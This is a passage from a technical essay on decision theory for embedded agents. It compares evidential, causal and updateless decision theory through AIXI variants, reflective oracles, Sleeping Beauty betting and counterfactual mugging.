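Cases involving twins make EDT look attractive, but Everitt and colleagues also describe a case that favours CDT. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant effects. An agent that enjoys petting kittens is offered one to pet. Petting it would be evidence that the agent has the parasite, so under EDT the agent should refuse. Under CDT it should pet the kitten, because petting can't cause an infection.

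If the agent makes a series of choices, EDT also has two versions, because the agent can condition on its next act alone or on its whole policy. Suppose the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions on its policy knows that it would refuse any kitten it met, counts this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next act sees the doctor, because it hasn't yet refused a kitten. CDT has only one sequential version, because future interventions provide no evidence.

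That version of CDT learns from acts already performed. An agent that petted a kitten yesterday can conclude today that it probably has the parasite. Meulemans and colleagues describe CDT more simply, as updating on percepts but not actions. An agent that followed their description literally would ignore yesterday's petting as well, discarding good evidence about its health.

Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by whether they win, which they think means taking one box in Newcomb's problem and petting the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem. Neither evidential nor causal decision theory does both. To defend this standard, they need a reason to count the correlation in the first problem and ignore it in the second, and the probabilities alone don't provide one.

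### What joint AIXI can fail to learn

Conditioning on acts also affects what an agent can learn. Wyeth and Hutter consider perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 in each cycle and receives the same bit back as its percept. Ordinary AIXI includes this environment among its hypotheses, with some fixed weight. The hypothesis predicts every percept perfectly whatever the agent does, so the probability that AIXI's mixture gives to the percepts, given the acts, never falls below that weight.

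In joint AIXI, the copying rule has to be part of a hypothesis that also predicts the acts. If that hypothesis keeps predicting the acts badly, it keeps losing weight, however well it predicts the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier result on Solomonoff induction to show that for some sequences of acts the joint model never fully learns the rule, and the probability it assigns to the percepts, given the acts, falls towards zero. No computer could generate such a sequence, so only an adversary more powerful than any computer could choose it.

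One can repair the failure by rescaling the model's predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols always sum to 1. In Solomonoff's scheme they can sum to less than 1, because a program may stop producing output. After the rescaling, the joint model learns to predict every deterministic environment, even when the actions are adversarial. The original model's missing probability must therefore have gone to the possibility that the sequence would end. If it had gone to the wrong percept, rescaling would not have been enough to make the model predict the copy with near certainty.

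Wyeth and Hutter assume adversarial actions because joint AIXI's own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses. Its search for the best action is harder to compute than anything those hypotheses describe, so the usual guarantees for prediction don't cover its behaviour. But joint AIXI doesn't choose its actions adversarially, and it may never produce a sequence that causes problems. It is an open question whether it learns to behave well under its own policy, and whether the rescaled model can learn environments that involve chance.

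They also mention a mixture that falls between the two decision theories, so there are more than two options for what to update on. It lets each hypothesis predict percepts conditional on acts, but weights the hypotheses only by how well they predicted percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture or the joint one does. A hypothesis in this mixture may use the act as evidence about the world, so the mixture gives some weight to EDT's way of predicting, but it weights all hypotheses by CDT's standard.

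### Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI

An agent's hypotheses can include its own behaviour only if they are as hard to compute as the agent. Computer scientists study problems this hard using oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions no computer can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle doesn't help here because it answers questions about computers, and an agent that consults it is more powerful than a computer. Predicting that agent would require a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

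A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a certain machine outputs 1 with probability greater than some number $q$. If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the machine would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

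Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects. Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that a computer can approximate one, with guesses that eventually settle on the right values. Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with access to such an oracle. Its hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach and consider it underappreciated, but they think its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

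Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an agent with one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another, its self-model, about its own policy. It evaluates each act by looking one step ahead and assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, then performs the act with the highest value. Because the self-model learns from acts chosen in this way, it comes to predict that later acts will also improve on earlier predictions. Looking one step ahead then has the effect of looking further ahead, and under certain assumptions Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches that of AIXI.

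One assumption is that Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues didn't show how to satisfy this assumption, but later work satisfied it with reflective oracles. Self-AIXI keeps its mixture over policies separate from its mixture over environments, so its acts are evidence about its policy but never about its environment. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it would learn how often it and its twin cooperate, but it would give the twin's cooperation the same probability whichever act it considered, so it would defect. An agent can therefore predict its own acts without following EDT.

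### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues replace the two mixtures with one. Their hypotheses are universes, each of which combines a policy for the agent with an environment that may contain other agents. The agent updates its credences in these universes on its acts as well as its percepts. They measure how closely a universe $\lambda$ ties the policy $\pi$ to the environment $\nu$ by

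$$S(\lambda)=\log\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)},$$

where $w$ is the prior credence. For the twins, suppose a policy is simply an act and the environment is the twin's act. Universes in which the twins match then have a value of $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or about 0.85 bits, and those in which they differ have −2.32 bits. The average is 0.53 bits. If the average is zero, the agent's policy gives it no information about the environment, and it behaves like an agent with two separate mixtures.

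The average is never zero under Solomonoff's prior, because similar agents make a universe simpler. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a joint model predicts at least as well, on average, as the corresponding pair of separate mixtures when universes are weighted by their prior credences. Someone could therefore prefer joint models for their accuracy alone. But the weights come from the joint model's own prior, so the result will mainly persuade people who already expect agents to resemble one another.

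These agents choose acts by conditioning on them, as EDT requires. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Conditioning allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. Neither reason concerns what the agent should believe. The second is about engineering convenience, and a causal decision theorist would reject the first because she thinks cooperating with a twin is a mistake. The joint model would describe the world equally well if the agent used it differently.

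The agents' predictions converge to the truth if they satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. Let $\rho$ be the agent's mixture and $\upsilon$ the real universe. The condition requires a constant $c>0$ such that

$$\rho(h)\ge c\,\upsilon(h)$$

for every history $h$. It holds whenever the real universe is among the hypotheses, since $c$ can then be the prior credence in that universe. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that the agent's predictions about the whole future then approach the true probabilities, with probability 1. The world need not be stable for this to work, so the other agents may be learning too.

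The condition is hard to satisfy when agents model one another. Suppose two players each consider a list of policies that the other might follow, and each plays the best response to her credences. If the first player's best response is not on the second player's list, we can add it. But this changes the second player's credences and hence her best response, which may not be on the first player's list. Adding it there changes the first player's best response in turn. The players need a list that already contains the best responses of players who use it.

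Reflective oracles provide such a class of universes. Meulemans and colleagues construct another with the reflective universal inductor, a mixture of machines that can all query the mixture's own predictions. This inductor is closer to Solomonoff's scheme than reflective oracles are, because it doesn't give arbitrary probabilities to the output of machines that never finish. But all agents that use it must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

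### Equilibria that depend on the prior

Once their predictions are nearly right, these agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Each agent has a prior credence of $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy. If the other is not a copy, the agent thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once its credence that the other is a copy exceeds one half.

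Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, so both agents start by defecting, and that a randomly drawn policy defects in the first round with probability 1/2, in both of the first two rounds with probability 1/4, and so on for the first few rounds. Each time the agents make the same choice, their credence in the copy hypothesis rises. It reaches 47% after three rounds and 64% after four, so both cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If $\alpha$ is small enough, they defect forever, because a pair of agents that always defect remains more probable than a pair of copies.

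In both cases, the agents' predictions become accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which outcome they reach, just as it doesn't decide between belief and disbelief in magic. The prior determines the outcome here, and one agent's prior can leave both agents with half the payoff they could have had.

An agent with separate mixtures can also cooperate, but for a different reason. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that considers an environment in which its own act makes the other player copy it. This hypothesis is false, because the other player is a separate agent who chooses at the same time, but it gives the right predictions, and the agent cooperates under the same condition on $\alpha$. In their most general setting, every subjective equilibrium of one kind of agent is also a subjective equilibrium of the other. The two kinds can't be told apart by their experience or behaviour, even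 though one treats its cooperation as evidence of its twin's and the other treats it as a cause.

### Acts that the agent never performs

All these calculations condition on acts, so Everitt and colleagues require every act to have a positive probability, and Meulemans and colleagues make a similar assumption. Including a single hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. But the agent's beliefs about a very rare act then depend on whatever unlikely hypothesis makes the act possible, so it may resemble the agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

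Suppose an agent has become certain that it and its twin will both cooperate. To calculate what defecting would bring, Meulemans and colleagues use a series of distributions in which defecting has a small probability, and let that probability shrink to zero. The result depends on which series one uses. With the payoffs from the first example, cooperating is worth 3, and defecting has these values:

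| How defection might still happen | Twin's chance of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both twins defect | 0 | 1 |
| Both twins act at random | 0.5 | 3 |
| Only the agent defects | 1 | 5 |

All three series have the same limit, in which both twins always cooperate, so observing mutual cooperation doesn't favour any of them over the others. Yet the agent should cooperate under the first row and defect under the last. Meulemans and colleagues define a version of the equilibrium that doesn't depend on each agent's own beliefs by supplying a common distribution over universes from outside, which specifies what unplayed acts would indicate. This makes the calculation possible, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

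In their general setting, they also prove that any deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent may be certain that every departure from its policy would lead to disaster, so it never departs and never finds out that it is wrong.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* gives an example of how much a joint model can leave out. A hidden bit is 0 or 1. At each step, an agent can either reset the bit by a coin toss or leave it alone, and then receives a noisy reading of it. Suppose each reading is wrong a quarter of the time. After one reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.75. A second such reading raises it to 0.90 and a third to 0.96. If the agent keeps leaving the bit alone, this probability can take infinitely many values, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

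If the agent's policy never leaves the bit alone more than twice before resetting it, only finitely many probabilities can arise, and a finite joint model predicts everything the agent and the environment will do together. A model of how the environment responds to the agent's usual acts can be derived from this joint model. But the joint model has no state for what the agent would know after leaving the bit alone ten times. A compact and perfectly accurate joint model may therefore be useless for deciding whether to change the policy, so a designer who wants a core to support such decisions must require more than accurate predictions of what will happen.

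### Whether causal belief comes from choice

The agent seems to be mistaken about causation when it thinks its twin copies it. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, question whether there is a causal fact, independent of choice, for it to be mistaken about. They ask whether it is rational to do $A$ in order to get $B$ because $A$ causes $B$, or whether $A$ counts as a cause of $B$ because it is rational to do $A$ in order to get $B$. They call the first view objectivist and the second subjectivist. The subjectivist reads CDT backwards, as an account of what causal beliefs are.

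Price and Liu's main example comes from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a small charge for each "Click!", which turns the case into a Newcomb problem. The envelope's contents are already fixed, so an orthodox causal decision theorist wouldn't pay, although people who pay are better off.

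Price and Liu argue that this leaves her with a dilemma. She can identify causes by some test unconnected with choice, such as that a cause never comes after its effect. She then has to explain why it is rational to respect that test when those who ignore it do better. Or she can identify causes by what it is rational to do. But then she can't use CDT to decide whether to say "Click!", because she has to know whether saying it is rational before she can know what it causes.

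Price and Liu compare this with chance. David Lewis held that nothing deserves to be called a chance unless knowing it could constrain one's credences, but he still took chances to be real. They think that causation is similarly tied to action, and that Lewis missed the parallel.

Their view also explains why one might take one box and still pet the kitten. In their example of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, people who give up smoking to lower their probability of cancer have the gene just as often as people who would otherwise smoke, so they lose a pleasure and gain nothing. The same would be true of people who refuse kittens to be free of a parasite. One-boxers, by contrast, do end up richer. This distinguishes the cases by how people fare when they act for a certain reason, without assuming any causal facts.

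An embedded agent therefore has to condition on performing the act for its present reasons, not just on the act itself, so its model has to include those reasons.

In the twin case, a causal decision theorist can reply that someone who could see what the twin was doing would advise the agent to defect, whichever act she saw. This gives a reason to treat the twin's act as fixed that doesn't depend on a convention about time. Price and Liu would answer that she is assuming the twin would have acted the same way if the agent had chosen differently, and that this is the point in dispute. Neither side seems able to settle the dispute without appealing to a view about rational choice. The appeal to riches is also weaker when a decision occurs only once, because there may be no record of how people who made it fared.

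If the subjectivists are right, an epistemic core can't work out all the causal relations before passing them to a neutral decision system, though it could still supply conditional probabilities. If the objectivists are right, the core can supply causal relations too, but it has to learn them from something other than the probabilities of acts and percepts.

### How much of the decision rule a shared model contains

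An agent can predict its acts and percepts with one model and still keep belief separate from choice. Meulemans and colleagues point out that one can take the conditional predictions $\rho(e\mid h,a)$ from a joint model and give them to an ordinary planner, which treats them as a fixed environment and performs the same acts. Their agents don't use the model's predictions of their own acts when they plan without limit. The class of universes needn't reflect the agent's goals either, since a class built with reflective oracles contains agents with many different rewards, so a designer could build the predictor first and choose the rewards later.

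Belief and decision are harder to separate in agents that plan only a few steps ahead. Like Self-AIXI, these agents evaluate an act by predicting what they will do afterwards. Their model then learns from the choices they make and uses them to predict later ones. Belief and choice are still distinct steps in each cycle, but we can't work out what either will lead to without considering the other.

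The decision rule also helps determine which beliefs are true. Meulemans and colleagues note that the real universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on both its prior and its method of planning. The two players from the earlier example each have a prior credence of 0.1 that the other is a copy. If they condition on their acts, they cooperate from the fifth round, and the correct forecast for the tenth is mutual cooperation. If they treat their acts as interventions, they never cooperate, and the correct forecast is mutual defection. Their initial credences and the events of the first four rounds are the same in both cases, so a forecaster could not tell which forecast was right without knowing their decision rule.

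## Self-locating beliefs, updating and the choice of policies

An agent with a copy in its world can know every fact about that world and still not know which of the two it is. Memory loss can put a single person in a similar position if it leaves her unable to tell which of two days it is. Philosophers use the term "self-locating beliefs" for beliefs about who, where or when one is, and they disagree about how to form them. Garrabrant thinks we should drop the word "belief" in the best-known case and ask which gambles to take.

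### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga made this case famous in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel the same to her, and she knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

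Halfers answer 1/2. David Lewis argued that this was Sleeping Beauty's credence on Sunday and that she has learned nothing relevant since, because she already knew she would wake at least once.

Thirders answer 1/3. Elga pointed out that if the coin landed tails, Beauty has no reason to think Monday is more likely than Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, since the experimenters could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. The three possible wakings must then be equally probable, and only one of them follows heads. If the experimenters repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads, although about half of the tosses would land heads.

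The dispute continues. In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026) defends a credence of 1/2 in heads, both for the original case and for a version based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues that Lewis's followers can't consistently keep to 1/2 if Beauty dreams, because her credence in heads is 1/2 while she is dreaming, and being woken that day is evidence for tails.

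### The price of a ticket

Suppose that at each waking, someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs $x$ dollars and pays one dollar if the coin landed tails. The most she should pay depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. She can be sure that if she wakes twice, she will choose the same way both times. Under CDT, she ignores the other purchase, because her present choice doesn't cause it. Under EDT, she counts it, so if the coin landed tails, she gains $2(1-x)$ dollars by buying the ticket.

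| | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | $\tfrac12(1-x)-\tfrac12x=\tfrac12-x$ | 1/2 |
| Thirder with CDT | $\tfrac23(1-x)-\tfrac13x=\tfrac23-x$ | 2/3 |
| Halfer with EDT | $\tfrac12\cdot2(1-x)-\tfrac12x=1-\tfrac32x$ | 2/3 |
| Thirder with EDT | $\tfrac23\cdot2(1-x)-\tfrac13x=\tfrac43-\tfrac53x$ | 4/5 |

On Sunday, Beauty can calculate that buying at every waking has an expected value of $\tfrac12\cdot2(1-x)-\tfrac12x$, so she should plan to buy at any price up to 2/3. At 60 cents, the plan to buy is worth 10 cents, but a halfer who follows CDT will refuse the ticket. At 75 cents, the plan loses 12.5 cents on average, but a thirder who follows EDT will buy. The other two combinations follow the best plan at every price, because each gives tails extra weight only once, a thirder with CDT in her credences and a halfer with EDT in her payoffs. A thirder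 with EDT does both, and so counts the second waking twice.

A bookmaker can exploit the two pairs that depart from the plan. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a Dutch book that Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty bets 15 on tails at even odds, and at each waking she bets 10 on heads at even odds. A halfer who follows CDT regards all these bets as fair, so a tiny bonus would persuade her to accept them. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 overall in either case. A halfer who follows EDT declines the bet on waking because she calculates its expected value as ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5.

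*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares bets like these to a prisoner's dilemma against a clone. Each player expects to do better by opening a box, whatever the other does, yet they expect to lose 10 if both open one and nothing if neither does.

### Briggs on accuracy and betting

In "Putting a Value on Beauty" (2010), R. A. Briggs constructs a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT, and proves that in cases of this kind nobody can construct one against thirders who follow CDT or halfers who follow EDT. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

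One might hope to settle the matter by accuracy instead, without mentioning bets. Let $c$ be Beauty's credence in heads, and measure inaccuracy by squared error. If we add up her errors over all her wakings, she expects a total of

$$\tfrac12(1-c)^2+\tfrac12\cdot2c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c=1/3$. If we average her errors within each experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and the best credence is 1/2.

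Briggs argues that the choice between the total and the average also depends on decision theory. Beauty's accuracy on Monday doesn't cause her accuracy on Tuesday, so a causal decision theorist should count each waking separately. But her accuracy on Monday is decisive evidence of her accuracy on Tuesday, so an evidential decision theorist who counted the wakings separately would give tails too much weight. A separatist could still choose the total on epistemic grounds, by holding that a person's credence at each moment should be as accurate as possible, but would then have to defend that choice against a halfer who measures accuracy per experiment.

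Briggs gives one reason for thirding that doesn't depend on bets or accuracy. Suppose a friend shows Beauty a red paper on one day and a blue paper on the other, in an order decided by a die roll. On Sunday, she had a one-half chance of ever seeing red if the coin landed heads, and was certain to see it at some point if it landed tails. A halfer who updates on having seen red at some point therefore moves to a credence of 1/3 in heads, even though the colour seems irrelevant to the coin. She would do the same after seeing blue. A thirder's credence is 1/3 with or without the paper. Briggs counts this as a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to prefer CDT to EDT.

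Conitzer uses a similar case to show that EDT can fail even where halfers and thirders agree. Beauty now wakes on both days. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and a second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. In a white room, three equally probable cases remain, so her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" should be 2/3. Whenever the room is white or black, someone offers her a ticket that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

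Under CDT, she refuses because she expects the ticket to pay only 22. Under EDT, she treats buying in the white room as evidence that she also buys in the black room. Two tickets would gain her 18 if the coin landed "opposite", and one would lose her 24 if it didn't, so she expects to gain ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and buys. On Sunday, the same policy has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. One further bet on Sunday makes the loss certain.

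Her mistake comes from combining EDT with updating. Seeing white rules out the case where she wakes in a black room and then a grey one, the one case where buying in a black room would lose money. If she evaluated the whole policy using her Sunday credences, she would refuse the ticket. So the right way to use evidence here depends on how the agent evaluates acts. Schwarz similarly suggests that the answer in another variant of Sleeping Beauty may depend on whether we judge ways of updating by EDT or CDT.

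### Whether bets reveal Beauty's credence

A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT will pay the same price for the ticket, even though their credences differ. We could therefore infer Beauty's credence from the price only if we already knew her decision theory.

The price someone should pay for a bet can also differ from her credence. Suppose someone who has slept normally orders a ticket on tails from a machine that sells her two if a fair coin landed tails and one if it landed heads. She should pay up to 2/3 for each ticket, though her credence in tails is still 1/2. A halfer can say that Beauty's situation is the same. A price of 2/3 therefore doesn't prove that thirders are right, although the example doesn't show that halfers are right either.

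More complicated games don't all favour the same side either. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reports that Dutch book arguments generally favour thirding, but that in 2013 Shaw designed a game in which, he argued, halfers choose correctly and thirders incorrectly under both EDT and CDT.

Garrabrant's advice works well for Beauty's purchases, since the Sunday plan specifies a price without any self-locating credence. But someone who wants to know what is true will still ask how likely heads is. A designer could give Beauty a separate core that returns either 1/2 or 1/3, and either core could work without access to her goals. But the designer has to choose a decision system that suits the core, or Beauty will pay the wrong price.

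### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the correct decisions without self-locating credences. His agents use the chance of the coin, their utilities and the fact that the copies will decide alike. He assumes that an agent that would want to commit to a choice beforehand can do so and will keep to it.

The result depends on how much Beauty's wakings care about each other. If she adds up the gains at all her wakings, she pays up to 2/3. If she treats the Monday and Tuesday wakings as two people and cares about their average gain, she expects

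$$\tfrac12(1-x)+\tfrac12(-x)=\tfrac12-x,$$

so she pays only up to 1/2. If the average also includes ten other people, whom the tickets don't affect, the limit rises to about 0.65, and with a very large population it approaches 2/3. Even selfishness has two versions. A Beauty who values only one particular copy, and gains nothing if that copy never exists, pays up to 2/3. If she also values whichever copy exists after heads, she pays up to 1/2.

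A price of 1/2 could therefore come from a halfer who follows CDT or from someone with no self-locating credence who cares about averages. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. His examples support the weaker claim that we can't infer an agent's credences from its prices unless we also know its values.

Armstrong introduces linkings to cover agents that aren't exact copies. A linking is a restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if the agents will make it true by believing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two similar agents who believe they will decide alike both cooperate, which makes their belief true. The belief that they will decide differently isn't self-confirming, because it leads both to defect. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would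 do the same, and then maximizes expected utility on that assumption.

Armstrong adds that the causal decision theorist's assumption that the other agent decides independently can also be seen as self-confirming. As in the magic example, the agents can choose between two self-fulfilling beliefs, and they pick the one that leads to cooperation because it is better for them.

### Credences that make causal decision theory follow the plan

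Others keep self-locating credences and adjust them to suit the decision theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Suppose it gives each possibility a credence of one half. Taking one box causes the predictor to supply the million dollars if the agent is the simulation, and loses the agent a thousand dollars if it is real. CDT then favours taking one box by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

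The method also covers agents that merely resemble each other. In one example, Dorothea's twin Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first occasion. Theodora's chance of cooperating is related to Dorothea's as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and usually copied the majority. Dorothea should then assign credence 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations.

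Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever the other agents' behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's policy, there are credences under which CDT permits the best advance plan. If the dependence has sudden jumps, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief gives such credences.

This rescues CDT but somewhat weakens the idea of a self-contained core, because setting Dorothea's credence in being herself requires information about how Theodora's behaviour depends on Dorothea's policy. And if Theodora is only a sister who thinks like Dorothea, 6/7 looks more like a number that makes CDT give the desired result than an honest estimate of the chance that Dorothea is a simulation.

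### Counterfactual mugging

In all these cases the agent is uncertain which situation it is in, but planning and updating can also disagree when no uncertainty remains. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent knows all this and sees that the coin has landed tails.

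Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. After tails, the agent's credence in heads is zero, and paying loses $100. EDT doesn't recommend paying at that point, because even if paying is strong evidence about what Omega would have done after heads, the agent already knows that it will get nothing.

To see when such conflicts can arise, let $\pi(o)$ be the act that a policy prescribes after the observation $o$, and let $s$ be a state of the world. Suppose the probabilities don't depend on the policy, and each payoff depends only on the state and on the act performed after the observation actually made. The value of the policy is then

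$$\sum_o\sum_s P(s\wedge o)\,u(s,\pi(o)).$$

Each act $\pi(o)$ appears in only one part of the outer sum, so the agent can choose the best act for each observation separately. Dividing that part by $P(o)$ turns its probabilities into updated credences without changing which act is best. Planning and updating therefore agree if each branch's payoff depends only on what the agent does in that branch. The umbrella case meets this condition, so the walker's best policy matched what she would choose after looking. The argument does not cover counterfactual mugging, where the payoff after heads depends on $\pi(\text{tails})$, or Sleeping Beauty, where one branch contains two purchases.

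When the condition fails, it isn't obvious which answer is right. The LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* treats the conflict as a form of dynamic inconsistency, like that of people who set an alarm and then keep pressing snooze. An agent that foresaw such offers would bind itself to pay if it could. But once the coin has landed tails, no version of the agent in the actual world benefits from the payment.

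*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests viewing payment as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. An agent could then update as usual, with its core still returning a credence of zero in heads. It could accept that paying is a loss and pay anyway, as someone keeps a promise that has become inconvenient.

### Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

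Wei Dai proposed UDT on LessWrong in 2009 to handle cases like these. A UDT agent never replaces its prior with updated credences. The form most people now discuss works as follows.

1. The agent has a list of possible worlds, each of which is a computer program, and a utility function over what happens in all of them together. Its own decision procedure is also a program, and a world may run that program in several places, for instance inside a predictor.
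2. The agent considers every policy, meaning every way of assigning outputs to the inputs it might receive.
3. For each policy, a component that Dai calls the mathematical intuition module estimates how the worlds would unfold if the agent's program followed that policy.
4. The agent calculates the expected utility of each policy from these estimates and selects the best one.
5. It looks up its actual observation in that policy and performs the act listed there.

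If $E$ is a list of histories, one for each world, and $M(E\mid\pi)$ is the module's probability for that list given the policy $\pi$, the agent selects

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_E M(E\mid\pi)\,U(E).$$

In counterfactual mugging, the utility function gives equal weight to a world where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. The module predicts that a policy of paying gains 10,000 in the heads world and loses 100 in the tails world, and that a policy of refusing yields zero in both. The agent therefore selects the policy of paying, which is worth 4,950, and hands over the money when it sees tails.

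Dai's first version chose an output only for the input the agent had received. Dai changed this in 2010 because of cases like the following. One copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives the number 2, and each gets $10 if they choose different options. A copy that considers only its own input has no good way to decide which option to take. An agent that selects a whole policy can assign a different option to each number.

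In the ticket problem, a UDT agent will pay up to 2/3 without needing a credence about which waking it is in. It also doesn't have to identify itself with one part of a world, so some people see UDT as a way to do without bridge hypotheses.

### Where the epistemic core goes

UDT still has an epistemic part, although nothing in the agent turns observations into new credences. The agent needs to estimate what its worlds are like and what would happen in them, and it does this with the prior over worlds and the mathematical intuition module.

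The module estimates what would happen if a certain program followed a certain policy. These estimates need not depend on the agent's goals, because the policy would have the same results whether the agent likes money or hates it. One could therefore build a UDT agent from two parts, one with the prior and the module, the other with the utilities and the search over policies. UDT gives some support to Garrabrant's claim about research, because Dai found this kind of world model by thinking about decisions. It doesn't establish Garrabrant's other claim, that the decision system has to work inside the epistemic one.

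The prior is harder to classify as a belief or a preference. Once the coin has landed tails, the most accurate credence in heads is zero, yet the UDT agent acts on a weight of one half. If Dai is right that such weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, they belong with the utilities, and the only beliefs left are the module's estimates. If the weights are beliefs, the agent has good evidence against them. Perhaps they are best described as what the agent believed when it chose its policy, but that description is incomplete until it specifies when the agent made the choice.

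The module also inherits the five-and-ten problem. For every policy the agent rejects, the module has to estimate what would follow if a program gave an output that it doesn't give. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls these suppositions counterpossibles, because they are logically impossible, and discusses two approaches to them, one based on graphical models and the other on searching for proofs. Without a satisfactory account of such suppositions, the third step of UDT is not fully specified.

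In a variant of counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin toss. The agent pays if it selects its policy before the module works out the digit, but refuses if it selects its policy afterwards. So a UDT agent has to know when to stop calculating as well as which observations to ignore, and making the module more accurate would not give it that knowledge.

### Whether a UDT agent can learn

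Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that UDT has a problem with learning. Discussions of UDT usually assume that the agent's prior matches the decision problem. A realistic agent must learn which problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior that includes many strange worlds, and under UDT those worlds never lose their influence on the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent's prior gives equal weight to Earth and to a place called Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. If the reward is $6,000, refusing is worth 0.5 × 6,000 = $3,000 and paying is worth 0.5 × 4,950 = $2,475. The agent will refuse on Earth even after centuries of evidence that it doesn't live in Lizard World. If the reward were $1 million, a prior weight of 1% on Lizard World would be enough to make the agent refuse.

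An agent that updates can also have a strange prior. It might avoid apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it after death. But once it has ruled out Lizard World, the lizards no longer influence it, whereas they continue to influence a UDT agent whatever evidence it sees. A defender of UDT could reply that for every world that rewards a policy there may be another that punishes it. The influences might then cancel out, but not necessarily exactly.

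In Demski's other example, a mugging repeats every week, always using the result of the same coin toss. After tails, a UDT agent pays $100 a week forever. Some people find this reasonable, since the policy would have earned $10,000 a week after heads. Demski expects others to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the mugging depends on a digit of π instead of a coin toss.

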